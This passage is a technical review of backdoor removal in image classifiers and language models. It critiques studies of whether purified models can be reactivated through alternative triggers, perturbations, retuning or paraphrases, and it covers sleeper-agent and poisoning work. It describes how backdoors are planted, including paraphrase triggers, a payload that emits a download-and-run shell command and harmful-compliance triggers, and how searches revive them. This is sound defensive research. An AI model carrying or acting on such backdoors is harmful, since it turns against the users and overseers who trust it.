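Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss on clean images with their correct labels, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Xu and colleagues, this cut the average ASR of five backdoors from 99% to 2%, while plain fine-tuning reduced it only to 39%. Clean accuracy fell by a little over one percentage point.

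### Attacks on the purified models

The published figures for BAN and NAD cover only ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | FGA after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | FGA after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |
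| Average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 9.4% | 73.9% |

An ASR of about 10% means the original trigger no longer works. Clean models score about the same in this paper, presumably because the test images include real airplanes, which count as successful attacks when the model labels them correctly.

The introduction says that alternative triggers exceed 90% where the original trigger has fallen to chance, but none of the eight results in the table reaches 90%. The claim may refer to trigger-aware unlearning, for which the paper gives charts but no exact figures. Abad and colleagues report that unlearning brought the original trigger close to chance for every attack except Input-Aware, and that alternative triggers made before unlearning often still worked. Searching for new triggers on the unlearned model also succeeded, especially with larger budgets.

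The paper doesn't give the budget for the BAN and NAD tests, and it lists the default as 32/255 in one place and 8/255 in another. The larger one seems more likely, because at 8/255 the ordinary search reached only 22% on Input-Aware before purification, far below the 74% and 85% that FGA reached afterwards.

Abad and colleagues did not search for alternative triggers on a clean model. They tried only the original triggers on their clean models, found success rates near chance and concluded that these models have no backdoor region. The same test would lead to the same conclusion about most of their purified models.

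The white-box attack of Zhu and colleagues reached 85% on clean CIFAR-10 networks with one perturbation for all images and a budget of about 12 steps. FGA fitted each image separately, which is much easier, and probably had 32 steps, but it averaged only 81% after BAN and 74% after NAD. This isn't a direct comparison, because the networks and training differ, and Zhu and colleagues added their perturbation to images that already carried a trigger. Still, success rates of this size are not evidence that a backdoor survived.

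A comparison with QRA supports the same conclusion. In the later rerun, QRA reached an ASR of only 1.5% against exact purification. FGA succeeds against trigger-aware unlearning, a similar defense, plausibly because it has a larger budget and is not penalized for exploiting ordinary weaknesses.

### Unlearning the alternative triggers

Abad and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor with FGA's perturbations. They made alternative triggers with a budget of 8/255, fine-tuned the backdoored model on correctly labeled images containing these triggers, and ran FGA again. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the new run reached 97% for BadNets, 95% for Blended and 99% for WaNet.

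In their view, FGA draws on a broad region of feature space, so removing one alternative trigger leaves others to find. But the triggers used for the unlearning still had ASRs of 98%, 96% and 99% afterwards, which suggests that the fine-tuning had little effect of any kind.

For Input-Aware, the ordinary search had reached only 22% at this budget before unlearning, so there was little to remove. This is why Input-Aware looks like an exception, with 18% after unlearning.

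Ordinary adversarial examples could produce the same results. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of them is a weak version of adversarial training, which normally computes new examples as the model changes. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a broad backdoor from the general vulnerability of an undefended network. Unlearning may spread further in language models. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model to remove one backdoor can also remove others.

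### What counts as the backdoor region

Abad and colleagues define the backdoor region in two incompatible ways, first as a subset of the features that the model classifies as the target class and later as the set of all such features. Under the second definition, a photograph of a real airplane lies in the backdoor region, every clean classifier has such a region, and any successful targeted adversarial example is an alternative trigger. Their formal condition for an alternative trigger has the same problem, because it requires only that the model return the target class for most images.

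*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) shows that, without assumptions about the structure of the training data, one can't distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. An experimenter who knows the trigger has more information, but the second definition of the region doesn't use the trigger. The backdoor direction $d$ does use it, so the case for alternative triggers depends on whether movement along $d$ is specific to the backdoor.

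A perturbation that aligns with $d$ may not be using the backdoor, because real airplanes can lie in much the same direction. In the two-feature example, suppose a typical airplane photograph has the features (6, 2). The change from the average frog at (2, 3) to this airplane is (4, −1). The cosine between that change and $d$ is 0.63, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. A perturbation that gave the frog ordinary airplane features would therefore score well on alignment without using the backdoor.

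Some overlap is likely in real networks too, because only one linear layer separates the features from the class scores, and both the trigger and a real airplane have to raise the same score. Abad and colleagues point out that a network may misclassify a cat as a dog through the backdoor or through ordinary dog features, but they don't measure how much the two directions overlap. They could compute the direction from other images to real images of the target class, and count only the part of the alignment that this direction doesn't explain.

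Karayalçin and colleagues provide some evidence that the two can be separate, at least in vision transformers. Deleting the backdoor direction from their CIFAR-10 models lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points. One image in ten belongs to the target class, so the models must still have recognised most of those. The CIFAR-100 results are weaker evidence. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points, but the target class makes up only 1% of the images, so the models could have lost most of their ability to recognise it.

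Abad and colleagues find that FGA's perturbations align with $d$ more closely than those of the ordinary search, and that the difference grows with $\beta$, as expected from an objective that rewards alignment. Once the model gives the target class a probability near 1, the cross-entropy term has almost no gradient left, and the remaining steps mostly increase the alignment. A perturbation can therefore change the label through an ordinary weakness first and become aligned afterwards. They also say the two searches reach similar alignment, and infer that both converge on the backdoor region. But one would also expect similar alignment if moving towards the target class usually meant moving along $d$.

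Purification adds a further difficulty because scaling $d$ to length 1 hides how far the trigger moves the features. Suppose purification brings the mean of the triggered frogs from (6, 6) down to (2.3, 2.6), while the clean mean stays at (2, 3). The trigger now moves the mean by only (0.3, −0.4), a tenth of the original distance, but the scaled direction, (0.6, −0.8), still has length 1. It is also at a right angle to the old direction, so aligning with it would give no information about the old backdoor. Abad and colleagues note that the direction can be recomputed after a defense, but they don't specify whether they used the original or the recomputed direction on the purified models. Reporting the unscaled distance before and after purification would show whether a recomputed direction was still meaningful.

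The new triggers may also resemble the old ones more than the term "alternative" suggests. FGA can change a pixel value by up to 32 steps, compared with at most 51 for the Blended trigger, so the search could rebuild a fainter version of the original picture. The BadNets case is more convincing, because 32 steps aren't enough to draw a white patch on most images. The paper's similarity scores don't show how much the new triggers resemble the old ones, because they compare attacked images with clean ones.

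Abad and colleagues say the strongest evidence would be a universal alternative trigger, a single perturbation that works across many images and models, but they leave this for future work. Sun and colleagues' patches already work across images in unpurified classifiers. Applying their procedure to purified models would be a demanding test because its attack success rate on clean classifiers was only 6%. A rate of, say, 60% on purified models would be hard to attribute to ordinary fragility.

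## Defenses tested against reactivation

The six purification methods in the CIFAR-10 experiments predate reactivation attacks, so their designers only had to stop the original trigger. Researchers have since tested a few other defenses, some against perturbed inputs and some only against retuning.

### A pruning defense on traffic signs

IMS, the pruning method from *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, learns a mask that prunes the channels serving the backdoor and an inverse mask that prunes the channels serving the ordinary task. Neither mask prunes channels that serve both. In the ResNets for the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, at most about 10% of channels were eligible for pruning. To find the backdoor channels without the trigger, IMS perturbs clean images until the full network and the inverse-masked one give them the same wrong label. It then adjusts the mask so that the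 pruned network labels those images correctly.

IMS works well against the original triggers. With 100 clean images per class, it brought the median ASR on GTSRB down to 0.5% or less for BadNets, Input-Aware and BPP, a backdoor whose trigger reduces the number of colour levels in the image. The reactivation test then gives the attacker unlimited queries to the purified model and access to its output probabilities. These are the attack success rates with the perturbed triggers:

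| Backdoor | Network | IMS | SAU | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | ResNet | 61.4% | 0.4% | 58.5% |
| BadNets | MobileNet | 78.2% | 44.1% | 58.0% |
| BPP | ResNet | 19.1% | 41.6% | 43.8% |
| BPP | MobileNet | 28.3% | 26.5% | 44.1% |
| Input-Aware | ResNet | 44.2% | 22.8% | 73.9% |
| Input-Aware | MobileNet | 37.9% | 22.9% | 51.0% |
| SSBA | ResNet | 98.2% | 70.7% | 84.3% |
| SSBA | MobileNet | 94.4% | 67.3% | 94.5% |
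| WaNet | ResNet | 91.6% | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| WaNet | MobileNet | 51.0% | 43.2% | 52.8% |
| Average | | 60.4% | 40.3% | 61.1% |

The IMS paper says that IMS keeps the attack success rate (ASR) below 50% in half of the cases, but the table shows four cases out of ten, with a fifth at 51%. SAU does so in seven cases and FT-SAM in three. The paper calls IMS slightly more susceptible than SAU, but the average gap is 20 points. Leaving out BadNets with ResNet, where SAU's ASR is 0.4%, reduces the gap to about 16 points. The paper acknowledges that IMS does not improve robustness to reactivation.

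SAU's advantage is smaller if the defender wants the model to read the sign correctly. The paper measures this with the recovery difference ratio,

$$\mathrm{RDR}=1-\frac{\eta}{\alpha},$$

where $\eta$ is the share of attacked images that the purified model labels correctly and $\alpha$ is the model's clean accuracy before purification. A ratio of zero means full recovery. Since $\alpha$ can't exceed 1, the share of correct labels is at most 1 − RDR, and one can work out roughly where the attacked images end up:

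| Method | Target class | Correct class, at most | Some other class, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS | 60% | 31% | 9% |
| SAU | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| FT-SAM | 61% | 35% | 4% |

The extra images that SAU keeps out of the target class mostly receive some third label. This may be because SAU focuses on perturbations that fool both the backdoored and the purified model, rather than those that fool only the purified model.

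IMS also loses its advantage in restoring the correct labels of triggered images, which its designers emphasise. With the original triggers and 100 clean images per class, its median RDR across all datasets was 21%, compared with 37% for SAU. Against reactivation, the averages on GTSRB are 69% for IMS and 67% for SAU.

### How closely the test follows the published attack

The IMS paper attributes its attack to Zhu and colleagues. The published query-only attack has to use a single perturbation for all images and a limited number of queries, but the IMS version removes both constraints, which helps the attacker. However, the IMS paper doesn't state its perturbation budget, and a budget smaller than the published 0.05 could cancel the advantage.

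The absolute rates are hard to interpret without knowing how much the attacker could change each colour value. An ASR of 19% for BPP would be a strong result for IMS if the limit was 12 steps, but a weak one if it was two.

The test also has no clean model for comparison. The published query-only attack succeeded on 51% of images for clean GTSRB networks, and a search that treats each image separately could plausibly reach 60%, the average for IMS and FT-SAM. Assuming all three defenses faced the same attack, the results still show that SAU's models are harder to push into the target class, but not whether any of the three defenses removed more of the backdoor.

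### Adding noise to every query

A defender can also interfere with the attacker's search without changing the purified weights. Zhu and colleagues tested adding random noise to each incoming image, which makes it harder for an attacker who can only query the model to tell whether a small change has lowered the loss.

The table gives clean accuracy, then ASR, for noise bounds on the same scale as the attacker's budget. The test appears to use the Blended backdoor, because the noise-free ASR for FT-SAM equals the main experiment's ASR for Blended. The top row therefore repeats that experiment's query-only ASRs for Blended.

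| Noise bound | FST | FT-SAM | i-BAU | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ASR only) | 83.0% | 87.3% | 85.8% | 73.1% |
| 0.01 | 91.6% / 82.2% | 92.1% / 90.9% | 88.9% / 77.9% | 91.3% / 72.0% |
| 0.02 | 88.4% / 70.9% | 89.5% / 88.0% | 86.2% / 79.0% | 88.4% / 84.1% |
| 0.03 | 82.6% / 73.0% | 84.8% / 86.4% | 81.3% / 75.8% | 83.3% / 67.4% |
| 0.04 | 75.9% / 56.8% | 78.0% / 81.6% | 75.5% / 72.7% | 76.2% / 54.4% |
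| 0.05 | 67.2% / 58.2% | 70.1% / 74.6% | 68.1% / 72.3% | 68.0% / 56.7% |

In Zhu and colleagues' figures, adding large noise to queries doesn't stop the attack, although they write that such noise damages accuracy "despite failed attacks" and list noisy queries as a limitation of their method. At a noise bound of 0.05, equal to the attacker's whole budget, the attack still succeeds on 57% to 75% of images. Raising the bound from 0.01 to 0.05 lowers the model's accuracy by 23 points on average, but lowers the attack's success rate by only 15. This is a poor trade for the defender, because a model that mislabels a third of ordinary photographs is of little use.

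The attack probably survives because it is universal. If the noise is independent from image to image and makes the loss on one image fluctuate by $\sigma$, the average loss over $n$ images fluctuates by only $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 3% of $\sigma$ for 1,000 images. The attacker can therefore still tell a helpful change from a harmful one. Someone who attacks a single image, as in the IMS test, can average out the noise only by repeating each query many times.

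The attacker could also fix a flaw in the search by remeasuring the current perturbation's loss from time to time. The published algorithm accepts a new perturbation only if its loss is lower than the lowest measured so far. Under noise, a perturbation can get a low loss by chance, causing the algorithm to reject better ones later.

The individual figures are noisy too. SAU's ASR rises from 72% to 84% when the noise bound doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, though more noise has no obvious reason to help the attacker. Differences of a few points between neighbouring cells therefore don't mean much.

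White-box and transfer attackers find the perturbation on their own computers, so the defender's random noise can't disrupt their search. It can only weaken the finished perturbation, and it rarely cancels a specific pattern spread over thousands of pixel values.

### Moving the weights away from the backdoored model

Zhu and colleagues expect their attack to work less well if a defender lowers both the ASR and the backdoor existence coefficient, though they add that nobody can optimise the coefficient directly. Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), the defense that Min and colleagues propose, has the related aim of moving the purified weights further from the backdoored ones.

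The path in the name is a straight line between two networks. Let $W_0$ be the backdoored model's weights and $W_1$ the purified model's. Each point on the line is a network with the weights

$$W(t)=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

At $t=0.3$, for example, each weight is 70% of its value in the backdoored model plus 30% of its value in the purified one. Min and colleagues measured how well the original trigger works along this line. For ordinary purification methods, the ASR climbs above 20% in the half of the line nearer to the backdoored model. Exact purification, which uses the real trigger, keeps the ASR low until more than 80% of the mixture comes from the backdoored model. They conclude that the ordinary methods stop too early, at a solution that has a low ASR but is still close to the backdoored model.

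PAM starts from the backdoored weights and trains on clean images and on images with triggers recovered by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels. Before each update, it steps from the current weights $W$ back towards $W_0$, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to $W$:

$$\tilde W = W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|_2},\qquad W\leftarrow W-\eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\tilde W).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\rho$ is the length of the step back. Suppose a network has only two weights, currently (0, 0), and its backdoored version has (3, 4). The difference has length 5, so with $\rho=0.5$ the gradient is computed at (0.3, 0.4). The backdoor is more active there than at (0, 0), so the loss is higher and the update counters the backdoor more strongly.

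The published averages for ResNet-18, with 5% of the training data poisoned, are:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before PAM | Clean accuracy after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after PAM and retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 92.7% | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.8% | 75.6% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 73.1% | 68.2% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

This is far better than the 91% that retuning reached on CIFAR-10 after the five other methods. The step back appears to be responsible, because retuning still brought models back to 92% or more after a defense that combined BTI-DBF's recovered triggers with sharpness-aware minimisation. The paper's text somewhat overstates the results. It reports an average below 4.5% after retuning on all three datasets and an accuracy loss of around 2%, but Tiny ImageNet shows 7.5% and a loss of almost five points.

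The defender also has to choose $\rho$. For Blended on CIFAR-10, retuning brings the ASR back to 33% at $\rho=0.1$ but only to 3% at $\rho=0.5$. Min and colleagues used 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and 0.9 for BadNets and their clean-label attack. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tailor $\rho$ to it, so the researchers suggest selecting a value that keeps clean accuracy above a threshold, such as 92%.

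All of these results concern retuning. Min and colleagues report no result for PAM against QRA, their input-level attack. In the later rerun by Zhu, Wei and colleagues, QRA reached 31% against PAM, compared with 45% to 56% against the ordinary methods. PAM therefore offers some protection against changed inputs, but much less than its results against retuning suggest.

Even the 31% may make PAM look more robust than it is. PAM is designed to keep retuned copies from relearning the backdoor, which leaves QRA little to imitate. A white-box search that aims directly at the target class would be a harder test.

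### Resistance to re-poisoning

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) proposed OrthoPurify, a defense for models that give text answers to questions about images. In the main experiments, the backdoor is in the adapter, a small module that converts image features into a form the language model can use. When the image contains the trigger, the model outputs "you have been hacked lol".

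The defender has the adapter's published weights from before fine-tuning, and so can calculate the change $\Delta W$ that fine-tuning made. OrthoPurify compares the main directions of this change with those from a short fine-tuning run on 64 clean examples. Most directions nearly coincide, but a few are almost at right angles to anything in the clean run. OrthoPurify collects those in a matrix $D$ and removes their contribution from the backdoored weights $W_{\mathrm{bd}}$:

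$$W_{\mathrm{pur}} = W_{\mathrm{bd}} - \Delta W\,D D^{\top}.$$

The attack success rate with the original triggers was between 82% and 100% at first and fell to zero in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six backdoors.

Yang and colleagues then tested what they call resistance to backdoor reactivation. They fine-tuned the purified models again on 10 to 500 poisoned examples, using BadNets and TrojVLM, a backdoor designed for vision-language models. Models purified by two pruning methods regained a high ASR with as few as 50 examples, while the ASR after OrthoPurify rose much more slowly. They conclude that an attacker has to rebuild the backdoor from scratch.

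This test is a form of the retuning attack. It is less strict at the upper end, where 500 poisoned examples would probably plant a backdoor even in a clean model, since planting the original ones took about 300 (10% of 3,000). The comparison also lacks an adapter that never had a backdoor. If OrthoPurify's curve matched that adapter's, the claim about rebuilding the backdoor from scratch would be well supported.

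Even a perfect result would leave open whether a changed input can produce the target phrase. For example, suppose a single neuron computes a score $s=w\cdot x$ from weights $w=(2,1)$ and inputs $x=(1,1)$, and the backdoor needs a score of 4. The current score is 3. An attacker who retunes the model can reach 4 by raising the first weight by 1, while an attacker who changes only the input can reach it by raising the first input by 0.5.

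If the weights are doubled to (4, 2) and the required score to 8, the retuning attacker has to raise the first weight by 2, twice as much as before, but the input-level attacker still has to change the input by only 0.5. Doubling makes the neuron harder to retune without making it harder to fool. Real networks are more complicated, but there too re-poisoning measures how the output responds to changes in the weights, while a perturbation exploits how it responds to changes in the image.

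OrthoPurify may also leave some of the backdoor response for a perturbation to exploit. Yang and colleagues report that up to 17% of the energy along the hijacked directions remains after purification. Energy is a squared quantity, so the remaining response could have up to about 41% of its original strength. In a purely linear layer, features about 2.4 times as strong along those directions would then restore the full response. It is an open question whether a small change to the image could produce such features.

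Yang and colleagues tested an attacker who plans for the defense during training. They add a penalty that keeps the backdoored weight change close to the directions of clean fine-tuning. With a weak penalty, the backdoor works, but OrthoPurify removes it if the defender lowers the angle threshold from 50° to 20°. With a strong penalty, the backdoor fails even without a defense. An input-level attacker instead acts after purification, when the defender can no longer change the threshold in response.

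A direct test would hold the purified adapter fixed and search for a perturbation of the triggered image that makes the model output the target phrase. The control would be an adapter fine-tuned only on clean data.

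## Evidence from language models

An attacker who can only submit text has to revive a language model's backdoor with a different prompt. To match the image experiments fully, a study would have to purify a backdoored language model, search for a prompt that brings back the planted behaviour, and run the same search on a clean model. None of the studies discussed here does all three. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) tries new prompts on purified models but takes them from a fixed list. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompts and uses clean controls, but on models that had not been purified.

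### Why the image search does not carry over

Projected gradient descent repeatedly changes every pixel value by a small amount, but text can't be changed this way. A language model takes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and there is nothing in between two tokens. The model converts each token into an embedding, for which a gradient can be calculated, but a small step along the gradient almost always leads to an embedding that belongs to no token. Searches over text therefore use the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, and then run the model to see which ones help. The attack on CLIP avoided this problem by perturbing only the image.

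Text also has no natural equivalent of a small perturbation budget. Changing pixel values by 12 steps out of 255 is hard to see in a photograph, but even the smallest change to a sentence, one token, can reverse its meaning. In one ToxScreen backdoor, the trigger in the poisoned prompts is "the year is 2027", which differs by one digit from "the year is 2026", a phrase in the clean prompts that the model learned to treat as ordinary. Limiting the number of added tokens doesn't narrow the search much, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{25}$ suffixes of five tokens.

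Finally, a language model's output is open-ended, so the experimenter needs a rule for which texts count as the planted behaviour. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, it is enough to check whether the model chose the target class out of ten. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) studies a backdoor that makes a model refuse harmless requests, and it counts any response containing "sorry", "will not", "is unsure" or certain other phrases as a refusal. A helpful answer explaining that a plant will not survive frost would therefore count as a successful attack. Such errors are rare on ordinary prompts, where the keyword rules match at most 4.5% of the backdoored models' responses. However, a search for prompts that maximise the score could still favour ones whose helpful answers happen to contain the keywords.

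Using another language model as the judge can also produce misleading scores. When Hughes and colleagues pruned their models by 90%, scores on a general-knowledge test fell to chance, but the attack success rate of a backdoor that makes responses strongly negative rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%. They take this as a sign that the backdoor persists and sometimes grows stronger, but the judge may have labelled broken text as negative. Scoring the same pruned models on prompts without the trigger would show which explanation is right.

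### Other phrasings of the trigger

Before purification, a language model's backdoor can respond to phrases that were not used in training. Hughes and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests that refer to Joe Biden by various descriptions, such as "President Biden". In Llama-3.1-8B, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, with an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 97%, although neither was a planted trigger. These names are alternative triggers like those found for image classifiers, except that anyone could think of them without running a search.

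An attacker can also design a backdoor from the start to respond to varied triggers. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) plant a backdoor whose trigger is a way of rephrasing a prompt. They attack preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses marked as better and worse. The attacker rephrases some of the prompts and swaps the marks on their responses, so that the model learns to prefer the harmful response whenever a prompt is phrased in this way.

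A language model called the generator writes the paraphrases. Two other models, a strong and a weak discriminator, learn to tell them from ordinary prompts. The generator learns to produce paraphrases with a high score

$$S = s + \alpha D_{\mathrm{strong}} - \beta D_{\mathrm{weak}},$$

where $s$ measures how well a paraphrase keeps the original meaning, and each $D$ measures how reliably that discriminator detects it. (The paper defines the two $D$ terms as detection errors, but then the signs would reward the opposite of what its text describes.) A high score requires a pattern that a capable model can learn and a small one misses. Without the weak discriminator, the generator tends to insert the same string into every prompt.

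Poisoning 3% of the training data, about 2,250 of 75,000 preference pairs, is enough to install the backdoor. Pathmanathan and colleagues report that after a defender trains the model to ignore the trigger, the attacker can still use paraphrases of it. This is plausible because a defender who finds only some of the paraphrases can train only against those, and the rest may keep working.

The attacker in this study never sees the victim's weights, so the variants aren't fitted to weaknesses of the purified model. This makes them better evidence of a surviving backdoor than a perturbation optimised against one network. However, an odd paraphrase might also weaken refusals in a clean model, so the same paraphrases need testing there too. If they work only on the purified model, the defender has removed only part of a broad trigger, and using a variant doesn't revive the backdoor because that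 variant was never disabled.

### Removing a direction instead of a phrase

In contrast, Fu and Gao found that purification with one phrase can also disable others. They study LoRA adapters, which customise a language model by adding a product of two small matrices, $BA$, to each of its frozen weight matrices. People share these adapters online, and they can contain backdoors. In the main experiment, a comment in programming syntax at the end of the prompt makes the model output a shell command that would download and run a script. The attacker needs only 50 poisoned examples among 1,000 ordinary ones.

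The purification method compares the adapter's output on 12 prompts with and without each of six added phrases. From these 72 differences it extracts the main direction $u_1$ for each adapted matrix and removes it:

$$B' = (I - u_1u_1^{\top})\,B.$$

Fu and Gao then test 50 new instructions with 20 suffixes each. The attack success rate falls from 70.3% to 0.0% in the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters.

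The method works even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. In an adapter with three triggers and three payloads, purification with one known trigger also disabled the other two, and so did purification with polite endings such as "thank you". This works because $B$ stretches some directions more than others. Suppose it stretches one direction by 3 and another by 2, which is close to the typical ratio in this model. A phrase that changes the input by 1 in each direction then changes the output by 3 and 2, so the change points 34° from the stronger direction instead of 45°. Almost any added phrase therefore helps the defender find the direction in which the adapter has the most effect, and the backdoor in a poisoned adapter tends to use that direction too.

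This also means the method removes whatever the adapter does most strongly. When Fu and Gao applied it to a harmless adapter trained to give short answers, the average answer grew from 56 characters to 119, compared with 141 for the model without an adapter.

They also tried triggers that aren't suffixes, again using only polite endings for the purification. These are the attack success rates with each backdoor's own trigger:

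| Trigger | Before | One direction removed | Six directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment at the end | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Natural business phrases | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clause at the start or in the middle | 83.3% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Sentence rewritten with a double negative | 100% | 54.2% | 0.0% |
| Two clauses that must occur together | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The double negative survives best when only one direction is removed, probably because a change to the whole sentence spreads over several directions. Removing six of the eight available directions disables it but also removes about two thirds of $B$ by norm.

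Of the tests here, these come closest to testing input-level reactivation, because they cover trigger forms that the defender didn't use. But nobody searched for a suffix that would work on the purified model, so the 0.0% has the same weakness as a low ASR for an unmodified image trigger. Removing one direction leaves the trigger response at 58% of its original size, and a search could try to amplify what remains.

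The suffix list is also a weak test for larger models. Before purification, the backdoor in a three-billion-parameter model responded to the exact trigger every time but to the 20 suffixes only 5.4% of the time, so a fall to zero on those suffixes is little evidence of thorough removal. Retraining is more revealing. Five poisoned examples brought the attack success rate of the purified half-billion-parameter model back to 100% in one epoch, while the base model stayed at 0%.

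### What a weight edit rules out

The method of Kim and colleagues, called NEEDLE, also removes directions, but from the weights of the language model itself. At each edited layer, they derive a backdoor direction $b$ from the difference in average activations between triggered and ordinary prompts, much as in the image studies. They then change the layer's output matrices so that each edited matrix $W^{\star}$ satisfies

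$$b^{\top}W^{\star}=0.$$

For any input $z$, such a matrix outputs $W^{\star}z$, whose component along $b$, $b^{\top}W^{\star}z$, is zero. If $b$ is (0.6, 0.8), for instance, the matrix can output (4, −3) or (8, −6), but never (3, 4). This holds for every prompt, even untested ones, so it rules out more than a low ASR does.

Kim and colleagues' edit doesn't rule out reactivation. It leaves the first 11 layers unchanged, and those layers can still write along a later layer's backdoor direction. The planted behaviour may also depend on other directions. On Qwen3-4B, one of their two main models, the original triggers for the backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests still work on 11.5% and 15.5% of prompts after the edit. The edit therefore leaves some way to trigger the behaviour, and a different prompt might trigger it more often.

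Kim and colleagues don't test whether changing only the input can revive a removed backdoor. They assume the defender knows the trigger, and they use the same trigger to find the backdoor direction and to measure success. NEEDLE lowers the average attack success rate over six backdoors from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen3-4B. The two triggers are a code word and a statement of the current year. Simple additional tests would be to misspell the word, change the year or translate the phrase.

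Fu and Gao ran their 20 suffixes on models purified with their own version of NEEDLE and measured an attack success rate of 27.5%. But the original trigger still worked on 58.3% of prompts, so the purification had already failed. The published version, by Kim and colleagues, protects directions involved in refusing harmful requests, while Fu and Gao's protects the adapter's main direction on clean inputs. In an adapter with only eight directions, this direction overlaps heavily with the backdoor, so the edit leaves much of the backdoor in place.

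### The same trigger in another request

Knowing the exact trigger isn't always enough to remove a backdoor. Kim and colleagues compare NEEDLE with a simpler method that inserts the trigger into 100 ordinary prompts and trains the model to give the normal responses. The simpler method cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 1% or less for backdoors that insult the user or refuse harmless requests. For a backdoor that inserts a secret key into computer code, the ASR stayed between 84% and 92%.

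The training prompts are the likely explanation. This backdoor requires both the trigger and a request for code, but the 100 prompts come from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. The backdoored model already responded normally to most of them, so the training had almost nothing to correct. A defender who tested the result on similar prompts would see an ASR near zero, but an attacker could get the key without an optimised string by adding the trigger to a programming question. This isn't reactivation, because the training barely affected the backdoor on requests for code.

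*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) shows the same gap between the prompts a defender trains on and those an attacker uses. The researchers searched for prompts that produced the planted behaviour without the trigger and trained the model to behave well on them, but the real trigger still worked. Training on such prompts can therefore make a model look safe to the people who found them without removing the backdoor. This is the reverse of a reactivation attack, in which the original trigger has stopped working and the attacker searches for another input that does. The experiment shows that a backdoor can fail on some inputs and still work on another, but not that a search can find the input that works.

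### Strings found by search

ToxScreen measures how well a search finds the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours are complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, responding in a strongly negative tone, and speaking badly of one named person. Each configuration has a clean control model trained on the same data without the poisoned examples. The defender knows which behaviour to look for but not the trigger, and may not know whether the model has a backdoor.

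The simplest search adds the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserts each entry into about 150 prompts, and ranks the entries by attack success rate. Across 28 combinations of model and backdoor, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. In two models trained to comply with harmful requests, it ranked first, with attack success rates of 97% and 87%.

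This setup favours the defender, because the real trigger is always on the list and the search inserts every entry at the position the trigger had in training. Hughes and colleagues' claim that the method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective seems too strong. In OLMo-3-7B, the trigger for labelling harmful prompts as safe ranked only 23rd, although the strongest version of that backdoor had an ASR of 100%. In Qwen3-4B, the trigger for complying with harmful requests ranked 345th.

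Other strings often produce the planted behaviour too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token had an attack success rate of 53% for the backdoor with the 97% trigger. In Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens made the model label harmful prompts as safe, so the trigger's high rank there means very little.

Gradient-based searches did worse than the list. A typical one looks for a suffix $s$ that makes a chosen response $y_1,\dots,y_n$ likely after the prompt $x$:

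$$\min_s\ -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p\big(y_i \mid x,s,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}\big).$$

This is the cross-entropy loss used in the image attacks, summed over the tokens of the response. Hughes and colleagues used the opening words of a compliant answer as the chosen response. They tried three gradient-based methods, and none recovered the planted trigger. The searches instead found jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

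The backdoors in these models were fully active. A search that misses an active backdoor would probably also miss a weakened one, so a string that such a search finds for a purified model is more likely to be a jailbreak than a new trigger. The result depends partly on the search's objective, though. Any jailbreak can produce a compliant opening, so a search for a more unusual response might find the backdoor more often.

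### Why harmful compliance is a poor marker

Many language-model backdoors make the model comply with harmful requests. Compliance is weak evidence of a revived backdoor because jailbreaks, the text equivalent of ordinary adversarial examples, can make clean models comply too. A backdoored model may also comply often without its trigger. Gemma-3-12B with ToxScreen's strongest backdoor of this kind complied with 45% of harmful requests when no trigger was present.

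Purification can raise the rate further. Kim and colleagues removed a backdoor from Gemma-3-4B that only made the model answer "You are stupid!". When they removed the backdoor's direction without protecting the model's refusals, harmful responses rose by 14 percentage points. A revived backdoor cannot explain any of that increase, because this one had nothing to do with harmful requests. The backdoor's direction overlapped with directions that the model uses to refuse, so removing it also damaged refusals. As with the image models, a fair control would therefore be a clean model that has been through the same purification.

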